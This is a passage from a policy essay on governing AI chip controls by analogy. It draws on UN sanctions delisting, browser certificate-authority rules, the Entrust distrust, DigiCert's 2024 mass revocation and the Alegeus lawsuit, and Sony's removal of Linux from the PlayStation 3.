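| 1 of 15 | Stays | Removed after 60 days |
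| 14 of 15 | Stays | Removed after 60 days |
| All 15 | Stays | Stays |

The right-hand column applies only if nobody refers the case to the Security Council. Any member can ask for a referral, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides. A permanent member might therefore be able to keep a name on the list by vetoing its removal. No state appears to have tried this. It would have to defend the listing before the whole Council after an independent reviewer had rejected it, whereas under the old procedure it only had to object in a closed committee.

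The committee has never overturned a recommendation, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a state that strongly disagreed would have needed to persuade fourteen others. This is also the advantage of the change for the petitioner, since nobody has to persuade the designating state.

A similar default applies when the designating state asks for a removal. On 24 October 2026 the committee removed three men it had listed as leaders in, or a fundraiser for, Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group that is also no longer on the list. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reprints the UN announcement, shows that the request came from the designating state and not through the Ombudsperson. The date was a Saturday, so the men were probably removed because a deadline had passed, without a meeting or a vote.

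### One approver against nine

Once the 1,000-chip cap is in force, the unanimity rule works against the chip owner and the cloud customer. All ten approvers must sign an exemption for the customer's 2,000 chips, so any one of them can block it without giving a reason, just as one committee member could once keep Kadi on the UN list. Waiting for the cap to expire doesn't help if the chips lock down when it does.

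The approvers could copy the UN's solution by appointing an independent reviewer. If the reviewer recommended an exemption, it would take effect after a short wait unless all ten approvers objected. The number of states needed to block it would rise from one to ten. For example, suppose the reviewer recommends the exemption on day 80 and the approvers have ten days to object. If at least one of them does not object, the exemption starts on day 90 and the run finishes on day 120, as planned.

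A guarantee processor could not run this procedure by itself, because it cannot verify that nobody has objected. The owner delivers the updates and would have every reason to leave out a valid objection. Somebody outside the chip would have to count the objections. The reviewer could do this and sign the exemption only after the ten days had passed, so the chip would have only one signature to check. To limit the damage from a dishonest reviewer or a stolen key, the ruleset could limit that signature to exemptions that name particular chips and last no more than, say, 60 days.

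This arrangement would suit appeals against refused exemptions and operating licences better than challenges to the cap itself. The Ombudsperson decides whether a particular person belongs on the list, but cannot review the Security Council's decision to impose sanctions. An owner who thought 1,000 chips was the wrong limit for everybody would still have to persuade the approvers to change it.

States also have a better reason to keep their veto over chips than they had over Kadi's bank accounts. If the committee removes someone from the list by mistake, it can relist them, though some of the money may be gone. But nobody can reverse a training run once it has produced a dangerous model, and the one approver who objects may be the only one with good intelligence. A threshold between one and ten objections might be easier to accept. If it took four objections to block an exemption, no state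 could block one alone, but a state with strong evidence would need to convince only three others.

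## Web certificate rules: how browsers and certificate authorities decide

Private companies can also change the rules on equipment that other people own, as browser makers regularly do. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine holder of the web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each major browser or operating-system maker decides which authorities its software trusts through its root program. An authority that loses this trust can still issue certificates, but after the next browser update, visitors to websites using them may see a full-page warning. Few businesses would pay for such certificates, so a single update can quickly remove almost all of an authority's value.

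Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, run the main root programs. Their decisions affect billions of phones and computers, usually without the owners noticing. A certificate authority is in roughly the same position as a chip owner, because the rules bind it directly. A website owner is more like a cloud customer, because a dispute between two other companies can interrupt its service.

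### Who votes on the common rules

Authorities and browser makers agree common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group. Authorities vote as "certificate issuers". Browser makers vote as "certificate consumers", together with a few companies such as Cisco whose other software checks certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* set out the procedure:

1. Any voting member can propose a ballot, but two other voting members must endorse it.
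2. Members discuss it for at least seven days. A revised version restarts the seven days, and the ballot fails if voting hasn't begun within 90 days of the latest version.
3. Members vote for exactly seven days by writing to a public mailing list. Each company has one vote.
4. To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and half plus one of the votes cast by browser makers. Abstentions don't count, but more than half of the active members must take part.
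5. Members then have 30 or 60 days to say whether they want to withhold a patent that the change depends on. If nobody does, the change takes effect.

A ballot can be blocked by nine issuers if 25 vote, or by two browser makers if four vote. The companies that the rules govern therefore have a collective veto, whereas aircraft owners can only submit comments to the FAA. Website owners have no vote. They can join as "interested parties" and write to the mailing list, but the voting members have discretion to remove them.

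According to the bylaws, the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers". Its rules matter because the root programs require certificate authorities to follow them, and each program can add stricter rules.

### From 825 days to 47

Every certificate expires after a fixed time, much as the rules on a flexHEG chip would. In 2019 the maximum was 825 days, so a company that sold its web address could keep a valid certificate for it for more than two years and use it to impersonate the new owner. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but browsers can't always check quickly and reliably whether it has done so.

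In 2019 Google proposed limiting certificates to 398 days, with endorsements from Apple and the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) explained that an authority could reuse its checks on a website for 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. All seven browser makers voted in favour, but the certificate authorities rejected the ballot by 20 votes to 11. The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, reports that the authorities cited disruption to businesses, as well as surveys by three authorities in which 83 per cent of website owners opposed the change. These surveys gave website owners some influence, although the authorities running them had their own reasons to oppose the ballot.

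Apple then imposed the limit without a ballot. Clint Wilson told a Forum meeting in February 2020 that the limit would apply to new certificates from 1 September (*Apple Program Updates*). He announced it on a public Mozilla mailing list on 3 March, 182 days ahead (Wilson 2020, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). The limit controlled only what Apple's own devices would accept, but hardly any website can do without visitors who use iPhones, so certificate authorities had to follow it almost everywhere.

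Apple gave a generous six months' notice but did not make the penalty clear. DigiCert's Dean Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, described drafting an answer for the Forum which said that Apple would reject longer certificates but not penalise the issuer. Other members pointed to the meeting's minutes, which showed that Apple would treat such certificates as a policy violation and might stop trusting the issuer altogether. In May, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, was still asking Apple to say so in its published article. A certificate authority that relied on the article alone could have badly underestimated the penalty.

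Kathleen Wilson, who worked on Mozilla's root program, would have preferred the Forum to decide, but wrote that "the ball is already rolling". In July 2020 Google proposed a ballot to update the common requirements with rules that root programs had already adopted, including the 398-day limit. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) records that it passed easily. Seven issuers that had voted against the limit in 2019 now voted yes, perhaps because they supported other parts of the ballot, which covered much more than lifetimes. Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, voted yes for the Greek authority HARICA but called the limit controversial. Cisco supported the limit but abstained because it disliked the precedent of adopting something the Forum had already rejected, as Purvis (2020) explained in *VOTING BEGINS*.

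The next reduction went through the Forum first. Apple proposed it, and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. Members discussed it for nine weeks before voting in April 2025, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records no votes against it.

| Ballot | Issuers (yes, no, abstained) | Browser makers (yes, no, abstained) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: limit of 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
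| 2020: existing root-program rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| 2025: gradual reduction to 47 days | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The 2025 ballot took effect on 16 May, ten months before its first reduction in the maximum certificate term, according to Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Results of Review Period*. That reduction sets a 200-day limit from 15 March 2026, according to Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum Passes Ballot to Reduce SSL/TLS Certificates to 47-Day Maximum Term*. *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, from another issuer, SSL.com, lists later limits of 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. By then, authorities will also have to recheck who controls a web address every 10 days.

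Website owners have nearly four years to prepare for the final step, and the ballot allows the schedule to change if problems appear. Issuers had long wanted a schedule like this. In March 2020, Beattie (2020), in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked for a five-year plan "that everyone can publish and get behind", ending with a four-month limit on certificate lifetimes in 2025.

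The vote of 25 to 0 probably overstates the support for 47 days. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that HARICA had earlier argued that 100-day certificates would be secure enough without the strain of monthly renewals. HARICA still voted yes. After 2020, every issuer knew that Apple could act without the Forum, so a no vote would have achieved little. Issuers may also hesitate to oppose companies that can put them out of business.

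The issuers had a formal veto in 2019, but it only stopped the Forum from adopting the limit. An approver's veto over AI chips could fail in the same way. If four of ten states blocked the 1,000-chip cap, the United States could still make it a condition of its export licences, and owners who wanted American chips would have to accept it. A veto over common rules is of limited use to owners unless the approvers also agree not to impose stricter rules on their own.

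### Entrust's published record

A maximum certificate lifetime applies to all authorities, but root programs also make decisions about individual ones. The most important such decision in 2024 concerned Entrust, which *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes as one of the oldest authorities.

Root programs expect authorities to report their own mistakes in public. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* collects these reports and gives the number of certificates affected. The three largest groups of faulty certificates from early 2024 were:

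| Problem | Certificates | Revoked by 1 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No link to Entrust's published practices | 26,668 | 14,736 (55%) |
| Issued while those published practices contained misplaced text | 6,008 | Entrust decided not to revoke them |
| Missing the entry that identifies a web server | 1,176 | 310 (26%) |

The rules required Entrust to revoke the first group within five days. Entrust argued that the rules were ambiguous, that a missing link harmed nobody's security, and that revocation would disrupt its customers. It kept issuing certificates with the same fault for a time and proposed a ballot to remove the requirement. Entrust reported in Mozilla's *Entrust* that the 6,008 certificates followed the common rules and had the content it intended.

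Entrust's view of the risk had some merit, since even Mozilla called the incidents "relatively minor initially". But after a similar episode in 2020, Entrust had promised to plan to revoke certificates within the deadlines and never again to decide against revoking them. A certificate authority that judges for itself which rules matter is hard to supervise, particularly if it has already broken a promise to stop.

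In May 2024 Ben Wilson of Mozilla's root program wrote to Entrust on Mozilla's public mailing list, asking for a report by 7 June that explained the causes, compared them with the 2020 promises, and set measurable targets. Entrust learned what the complaint was and had a chance to answer, as a licence applicant does through BIS's letter, but here anyone could read the exchange and join in.

Entrust met the deadline, but readers found the report vague. It listed "establish cross-functional change control board" as a completed action without explaining what the board would decide. Mike Shaver, who had once overseen Mozilla's program, recommended that Mozilla stop trusting new Entrust certificates. In a second report, sent on 21 June, Entrust admitted that only a few employees had known about the 2020 promises.

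The discussion also exposed an omission that a private inquiry might have missed. Entrust had published an email to a customer with one passage removed, and a reader discovered that the passage told customers to select "Revoke within 30 days", although the deadline was five days. Entrust denied hiding anything and said that the 30-day option was a standard setting in its software, to which it had since added a three-day option. Shaver thought the email itself was not that bad and was more troubled by the deletion.

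### Google's decision and four months' notice

On 27 June 2024, six days after the second report, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. The announcement, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), applied the test in Google's root-program policy, which is whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google cited six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress. The announcement did not go through the incidents one by one or respond to Entrust's latest report, so it was much less detailed than the public record behind the decision.

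Google first planned to reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October. In September it moved the date to 11 November to match a Chrome release, which extended the notice to 138 days. Website owners could test the change in advance, and a company could keep using Entrust certificates on its own network by marking them as trusted on its computers.

Mozilla announced its own decision on 31 July. Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates* quotes Mozilla's finding that Entrust's latest commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it made in 2020 and broke. Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* gives Mozilla's cut-off as 1 December, nearly three weeks after Chrome's.

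Entrust could not get either decision reversed. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), its chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, expressed disappointment and promised to improve. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes his assurance to customers that the events had "no security implications". Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from SSL.com, and Mozilla supported the arrangement. By the end of January 2025, Sectigo was taking over Entrust's public certificate business, according to *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025). Entrust had been a certificate authority for more than twenty years and lost its place in the market within about seven months, though its customers had time to find another supplier.

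Google used the same approach in 2025 for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome stopped trusting their new certificates in August. The two companies had about two months' notice, half as much as Entrust had.

### Certificates already issued

Neither Apple's 2020 limit nor Google's Entrust decision affected existing certificates. A website owner could renew with Entrust on the last permitted day, 11 November 2024, and a 398-day certificate issued that day worked until mid-December 2025, almost eighteen months after Google's announcement.

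This protection will shrink as certificates become shorter. When each new limit begins, the last certificates issued under the old one can run to their normal end:

| New limit | Applies from | Last certificates under the old limit expire |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | September 2020 | December 2022 |
| 200 days | March 2026 | April 2027 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | June 2029 |

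If Google rejects an authority's new certificates after March 2029, a website owner who renewed just before the cut-off will have at most 47 days before their certificate expires. Shorter update lifetimes would reduce chip owners' protection in the same way.

To spare old certificates, a browser needs to know when the authority issued them. An authority could put a false date on a new certificate, so Chrome relies on signed timestamps from public logs where authorities record what they issue. Firefox uses the date in the certificate. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* argues that the certificate's own date is good enough when the authority isn't immediately dangerous. As long as browsers reject any certificate that lasts more than 398 days, a backdated certificate will still expire by a known date.

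SSLMate would have preferred browsers to restrict certificates by expiry date instead of issue date. Entrust's customers could then have replaced a certificate after the cut-off, for example if somebody stole its key, as long as the new one expired by a common final date.

A similar rule for chips would apply the 1,000-chip cap only to jobs that start after day 90. The cloud customer's run would then finish as planned. But a training run has no built-in expiry date, so an owner could start an enormous job on day 89 and keep it going for a year. The approvers would also need a final date, such as day 130, and proof of when each job began. A chip could sign a record when the run starts and prove its date with a public fingerprint, as for a timelock. It would be harder to tell whether the job running on day 100 was the one that started on day 60, because the owner could load new work under the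 old record.

### Public argument without an appeal

Entrust received better notice and reasons than a company on the US Entity List gets. It knew every accusation, could answer in writing, and could see what its critics had told Mozilla. Outsiders found contradictions in its answers, and other certificate authorities could learn from its mistakes.

The weaknesses are in how the root programs decide. The people who ask the questions work for the company that decides, and no independent person weighs the answers. The commenters don't have to be impartial either. One of Entrust's harshest critics had worked as an engineer at Let's Encrypt and at Google's own certificate authority, which gave him relevant experience but also ties to two other issuers. Customers had little direct say. Entrust spoke for them when it asked for more time, and several commenters criticized it for doing so.

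Other browsers decide separately, which is a partial check on a mistake by any one of them. But an authority needs several browsers' agreement to stay in business, and one large browser's refusal is enough to ruin it. A favourable decision from Mozilla would not have saved Entrust. Rowley and Trzupek, two executives of the rival authority DigiCert, put Chrome's market share at about 65 per cent in *Entrust situation*. Several commenters noticed that Entrust changed its position when Google's staff joined a discussion, after resisting the same argument from Mozilla.

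An appeal would have been fairly easy to add. Nothing changed for Entrust's customers during the 138 days of notice, so an independent panel could have read the public record and ruled before the cut-off, without Google postponing it. A reviewer would have the same opportunity if an authority decided to stop renewing one chip owner's firmware and waited 138 days to apply the decision.

### Discretion, competition and Chrome's market share

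Browser makers have a good argument for keeping the final decision. Any trusted authority can generally issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority endangers people who have never dealt with it. They can't inspect an authority, so they rely on the browser to do it. Ryan Hurst, a participant in the Mozilla discussion, asked whether root programs should wait for systemic problems to become catastrophic before responding. Shaver added that Entrust had no more right to be an authority than a newcomer, and that Mozilla would have required a newcomer with the same record to prove it had improved.

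This defence works best if trust is a service that the browser maker offers its users and can withdraw. It is less convincing once a certificate authority has built a business on that trust and the browser has most of the market. Entrust lost existing customers, whereas a newcomer that Google refuses loses an opportunity.

The competition objection is that some browser makers also issue certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 63 Meeting in Seattle, WA, USA* (2024) list a representative of Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority. The Forum's rules partly address this conflict by limiting Google to a single vote, which it casts as a browser maker, and by barring members from using the Forum to obstruct one another's products. But these rules cover only what members do in the Forum, and DigiCert explains that browser makers, not the Forum, decide which authorities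 to trust.

A rule can have a sound security purpose and still favour some competitors. Shorter certificate lifetimes make automatic renewal almost essential, which suits authorities that already do it well. When one person asked Mozilla to stop authorities from charging extra for automation, another objected that Mozilla would be "fiddling with the market". Shaver replied that Mozilla exists partly to do that when the market would leave users less safe.

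There is little sign that Google acted against Entrust to win business. Most of the evidence came from Entrust's own incident reports, Mozilla reached the same conclusion a month later, and Sectigo, an unrelated company, bought Entrust's certificate business. But a decision against a competitor deserves an outside check even when the evidence looks strong, because the company making it has something to gain. If a chip manufacturer rented out its own accelerators and could refuse firmware to other cloud providers, its decisions to do so would deserve the same check.

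## DigiCert's 2024 mass revocation: customers with 24 hours' notice

Entrust's customers had 138 days to move to another certificate authority. In July 2024, a month after Google's announcement about Entrust, thousands of customers of DigiCert, a rival authority, learned that they had about a day to replace their certificates. DigiCert had made a mistake when checking who controlled their web addresses, and industry rules required it to revoke every certificate that depended on the faulty check, even though the customers had broken no rule.

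### Two deadlines and no exceptions

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if someone has obtained the website's secret key, if the customer never authorised the certificate, or if the authority can no longer rely on its check of who controls the address. The authority has five days for most other faults, such as inaccurate information. Very short-lived certificates are exempt, but neither deadline has an exception for hardship.

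The security argument for this strictness is that anyone who wrongly holds a certificate for a bank's address can impersonate the bank. An authority that discovers a flaw in its checks can't quickly tell which certificates an attacker obtained, so it has to revoke every certificate that relied on those checks. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post by Matt Palmer, adds that every website needs to be able to replace a certificate within hours anyway, because a thief could steal its key at any time.

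### The missing underscore

Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert checked that the customer controlled its web address by giving it a random string to add to the address's public records. In one version of this check, the string became the first part of a new address under the customer's own and had to begin with an underscore. Some companies let the public create addresses under theirs, and they can block names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, one of their users might have obtained a certificate for the company's whole site. Rowley's *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the fault, traces DigiCert's failure to include the underscore to a redesign that began in August 2019. The fault affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers.

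DigiCert (2024) gave customers a different reason. It said the string might match a real address, but that the odds were "practically negligible". A customer who read this could reasonably have thought the deadline absurd. A participant in Mozilla's public discussion had to explain the real danger.

One of DigiCert's specialists later found that paying users of a service called No-IP could have created addresses long enough to exploit the flaw. After talking to No-IP, he concluded that nobody had wrongfully obtained a certificate. DigiCert had an interest in that conclusion, which came too late to affect the original deadline.

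### From notice to extension

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a second report about the delay, gives most of the times below, all in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July, 03:56 | Engineers report the cause of the fault |
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert discloses the problem publicly and says it does not expect to miss the deadline |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert starts telling customers that it will revoke their certificates |
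| 30 July, 02:10 to 12:56 | DigiCert discusses the likely disruption with browser makers |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer is seeking a court order |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants the order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours |
| 30 July, 22:19 | DigiCert tells customers how to request a delay |
| 1 August | DigiCert gives up sorting the requests and extends the deadline for everyone still replacing certificates |
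| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert finishes revoking all 83,267 certificates |

The longer a certificate authority spends investigating, the less notice its customers may get. DigiCert took 20 hours after its first public report to list the affected certificates and contact their owners, partly because the team that could search its database was not readily available. It said the 24-hour deadline for revoking the certificates started when it had the list. Critics thought it started when DigiCert identified the problem. If so, the deadline passed more than 18 hours before any customer heard about it.

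Customers seem to have had less than 24 hours. DigiCert's extended deadline was 19:30 on 3 August. If that was 120 hours after the clock started, the original 24-hour deadline was 19:30 on 30 July, about 21 hours after the notice. A reply to Obi (2024), in *Digicert revoking certain certs failing CNAME validation*, warned network engineers that anyone just hearing the news had about 15 minutes.

Many customers missed the notice. Some mistook the email for a scam, others said they never received it, and some learned of the problem from Reddit. Some had bought their certificates through resellers that did not pass on the warning.

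Operators of telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems told DigiCert that they could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. DigiCert at first refused every request, so it kept no record of which customers had good grounds for a delay. When it changed its mind, it asked customers to email their account number, a description of their exceptional circumstances and a completion date no later than 3 August (DigiCert, 2024).

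DigiCert received about 500 requests for more time, which would have taken 125 hours of staff time to review at 15 minutes each. It gave up on reviewing them and kept the remaining certificates valid until 3 August, including those of customers who had never asked. DigiCert later said the requests were unlikely to include truly exceptional circumstances, but it had not reviewed them before revoking the certificates, so nobody knows how many customers faced serious harm. Replacing certificates was still hard with the extension. heise's *DigiCert* reports that a large German telecommunications company ordered extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand of them.

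### *Alegeus v. DigiCert*

Alegeus Technologies, which runs a payment platform for employee health benefits in the United States, needed new certificates for 72 websites. Hundreds of its clients had to help with the replacement, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. On 30 July it sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before hearing the other side.

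The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarises Alegeus's case. Alegeus argued that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, and that it would itself face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It also argued that DigiCert had promised valid certificates and had caused the problem, and that waiting seven days would not harm DigiCert.

The order prohibited DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's website certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first. According to DigiCert's lawyers, the judge granted it about an hour after Alegeus filed its request, before DigiCert could respond. By contrast, BIS's Under Secretary has no fixed deadline for deciding an exporter's appeal.

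The judge had not seen the whole contract. Alegeus had supplied the main agreement, in which Palmer found no relevant mention of revocation. DigiCert said this agreement incorporated separate terms, which allowed it to revoke a certificate without notice when industry standards required it. The outcome of a hearing would probably have depended on those terms, but the dispute ended before one was held. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, the companies jointly asked the court on 2 August to lift the order, and the court did so the next day.

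heise warned that the court had treated a technical revocation as a breach of contract, which could expose certificate authorities to many more lawsuits. But a temporary order issued after hearing one side is a weak precedent on what the contract meant. The case says more about what a judge may do when a company claims that millions of people will lose a service that afternoon and nobody is there to explain the danger of waiting.

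### Who allowed the delay

DigiCert now had to either defy the court by revoking Alegeus's certificates or break the rules that browser makers enforce by withdrawing their trust, as Google had just done to Entrust. DigiCert obeyed the court and pointed out that the Baseline Requirements also tell certificate authorities to follow the law. Critics asked why it had not immediately gone back to the judge with the missing terms.

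The court order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the affected certificates. It's hard to say who allowed the delay for the rest, and nobody had clear responsibility for deciding whether a customer such as a hospital could have another day. Google's Chrome team wrote in the discussion under Rowley's report that it had no authority to grant exceptions to rules the whole industry had agreed. It thought DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and said that this delay alone would not lead to punishment. It also accepted that some customers faced real difficulties, with major implications for critical infrastructure. DigiCert later wrote that "Browsers indicated that there were exceptional circumstances".

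### Preparation against outages

Palmer had little sympathy for Alegeus because the company knew about the 24-hour rule yet had promised its own clients longer notice. He also argued that software can replace certificates automatically, and that an exception helps customers who chose not to use it. DigiCert's experience partly supports him. Customers most often said they missed the deadline because they had too little time, and many asked for a delay once they heard one was possible. But even some customers with automation couldn't meet the deadline.

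Some proposed remedies would have made the procedure much worse for customers. One participant thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. Palmer warned that browser makers might require almost instant revocation if customers kept winning court orders, so that nobody would have time to reach a judge. Tim Callan of Sectigo, a competitor, wanted DigiCert to refuse future certificates to customers who used the courts to block a revocation. DigiCert objected that this would punish people for exercising their legal rights, and its lawyers advised that courts would not enforce a contract that barred customers from seeking judicial review.

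The operators argued that an outage can do more damage than the flaw. Their argument looks fairly strong in hindsight, since DigiCert found no wrongful certificates, but nobody knew that on 30 July. A reader of Palmer's post made a better argument for Alegeus in particular. The reader reasoned that by suing to keep its 72 certificates, the company had shown that it had authorised them, so there was little risk in leaving them alone for a few days. This would justify exceptions for customers whose control of an address the authority could confirm in another way. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team suggested checking each address with several methods from the start, so that if one later turned out to be flawed, the certificate could still rely on the others.

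### Plans for the next mass revocation

Mozilla first considered allowing delays under stricter conditions. *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, September 2024) suggested that any delay should require an explicit request from the customer, with supporting information. Mozilla then insisted on the deadlines and made certificate authorities prepare for them. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes delayed revocation as a major focus of the policy that took effect on 15 March 2025.

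An early draft of the rule would have required certificate authorities to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates each year as a test. One authority objected in *MRSP 3.0* that its contracts did not allow it to revoke working certificates just to test a plan. The final rule requires annual tests but forbids revoking customers' active certificates for them.

Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* required every authority that issues website certificates to have a complete plan for mass revocations by 1 September 2025. The CA/Browser Forum adopted a similar requirement that July in *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which 29 issuers supported and none opposed, with only Entrust abstaining. The ballot required authorities to state publicly from 1 December that they maintain and test a plan. In June 2026, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) aligned its requirements with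 the Forum's.

*Mass Revocation Plans*, the text of the common rule, requires each plan to include measurable criteria for activating it, current contact details, ways to notify customers, and a timetable. Mozilla's sample plan would take effect when a problem affects at least 100 certificates or 1 per cent of a certificate authority's active ones. Auditors can inspect the plans, but authorities don't have to publish them. The rule does not require authorities to identify hospitals or other critical services in advance, or to give them more time.

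These plans should at least give customers more of the 24 hours. DigiCert set itself a target of listing affected certificates within six hours, and its staff met it in an unannounced test in 2025. If the 24 hours had started with the first public report, the 20 hours DigiCert took in 2024 would have left customers less than four. A list within six hours could leave them almost 18 if the notices went out immediately.

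Evidence from real incidents is too thin to show whether authorities now do better on average. In one case, on 13 October 2025, six weeks after Mozilla's deadline for having a plan, the Chinese authority SHECA failed to finish a revocation on time and postponed the rest until 21 October (wangjiatai, 2025, *SHECA*).

### Deciding in advance who gets more time

A chip authority could face the same choice. Suppose the approvers find a serious security hole on day 75 and order all chips shut down within 24 hours and kept off until a repair is ready three days later. The owner in the running example has rented 2,000 chips for a training run and another 100 to a hospital that uses them to read emergency scans. The training customer can save its work and finish on day 123 instead of day 120, but the hospital may have no safe way to wait three days.

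The approvers could decide such cases before an emergency by keeping a register of services whose interruption would endanger life. Cloud customers would need to be able to apply directly. An independent body should assess the applications, because the owner earns rent from keeping chips on, the manufacturer could end up in DigiCert's position, and a judge with an hour to decide may hear only one side. Registration could, for instance, keep named chips on for another 72 hours, and lapse after a year unless the operator showed that it had tested a backup.

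The main objection is that exempt chips would be a good place to hide a dangerous computation. Limiting each exemption to a small cluster would reduce that risk, but the approvers would still need the power to stop a registered service if it was the source of the danger. Exemptions might also discourage preparation, though this worry is weaker for chips than for certificates, because a website with a new certificate works exactly as before, while a hospital can prepare for its chips to stop only by paying for other computers that the order doesn't cover.

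Closing the register during an emergency would prevent a flood of requests like the one DigiCert received, but it would be harsh on a small clinic that had never heard of the register. The clinic could still go to court, so the approvers would need somebody ready to explain the danger to a judge within the hour.

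## Owners and cloud customers against their supplier: PlayStation 3 and Nayara Energy

Alegeus had to rely on its contract when it sued DigiCert. A chip owner who objected to a manufacturer's firmware, or a cloud customer who lost access to rented chips, would usually have to rely on a contract too. Two disputes suggest how they would fare. Sony removed a feature from games consoles that people had already bought, and Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner after the European Union imposed sanctions on it.

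### Four days' notice from Sony

When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could install the free operating system Linux and use the console as an ordinary computer. Sony called this feature "Other OS". It dropped the feature from new models in September 2009 but, according to owners who later sued, assured people with older consoles that they would keep it.

Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), a blog post of 28 March, gave those owners four days' notice that the next firmware would disable the feature. The only reason given in the post was "security concerns". The owners who sued alleged that Sony's real reason was to save money, and no court decided which was true.

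Owners could refuse the update, but their consoles could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, or play new games and Blu-ray films that required the update. Owners who installed it lost access to any Linux files they had not first copied elsewhere. Anyone who used the same console for Linux and online games had to give up one or the other within the week.

Some organisations had bought the consoles in bulk as cheap computing hardware. The US Air Force built its Condor Cluster from 1,716 of them and other off-the-shelf parts. Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, puts the cost at $2 million, against at least $50 million for the cheapest comparable supercomputer. The cluster could perform about 500 trillion calculations a second.

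The Air Force had little use for online games on its cluster, so it could decline the update without immediate harm. The laboratory told the news site Ars Technica that it would keep using the consoles it had, but that the change would "make it difficult to replace systems that break or fail". An AI data centre that declined an update might have the same trouble, because replacement chips would probably arrive with the new firmware already installed.

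### Eight years of litigation

An owner filed the first class action on 27 April 2010, less than a month after the update. Six more followed, and the court combined them. Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California dismissed the case in December 2011 (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2011).

The plaintiffs had compared Sony to a carmaker that disabled the batteries in its hybrids after selling them. Seeborg instead compared it to a carmaker with a private driving park that one day began admitting only hybrids with the battery disabled. Owners who stayed away would still have a working hybrid. Sony had never promised to run its network indefinitely, so it could set conditions for using it. Seeborg accepted that some owners had a hard decision to make, "but it was still a choice". He also thought the Air Force's complaint weakened the plaintiffs' case, because it showed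 that the consoles already in use kept working.

The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014). It upheld the dismissal of the warranty claims, partly because Sony's terms had told buyers that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". But it revived the claims for misleading advertising and unfair competition. The plaintiffs alleged that they had paid extra for a console that could both run Linux and go online, and that Sony had later made them choose between the two. If that was true, they had lost the extra money.

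The judges rejected a claim under the federal computer-hacking statute because owners had "voluntarily installed" the update. On unfair competition, however, they accepted for the time being that owners couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, since refusing the update meant losing access to the network. These conclusions can both be right, because whether Sony had permission to change the software is a separate question from whether the owners had a decent alternative.

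The case never went to trial. Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3* reports that in 2016 Sony offered $55 to each owner who could prove they had bought an older console and used Linux on it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the deal in January 2017. Courthouse News reports that she objected to the claims process and to a request for $2.25 million in lawyers' fees.

On 8 June 2018, the judge in the Northern District of California's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* approved a revised settlement. Sony admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $3.75 million, of which $1.25 million went to the lawyers and $3,500 to each of the five named plaintiffs. Before administrative costs, the remainder was enough for about 38,000 payments of $65, the planned amount for each valid claim. The settlement covered only people who had bought a console for personal, family or household use, so neither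 the Air Force nor a company with its own cluster could claim.

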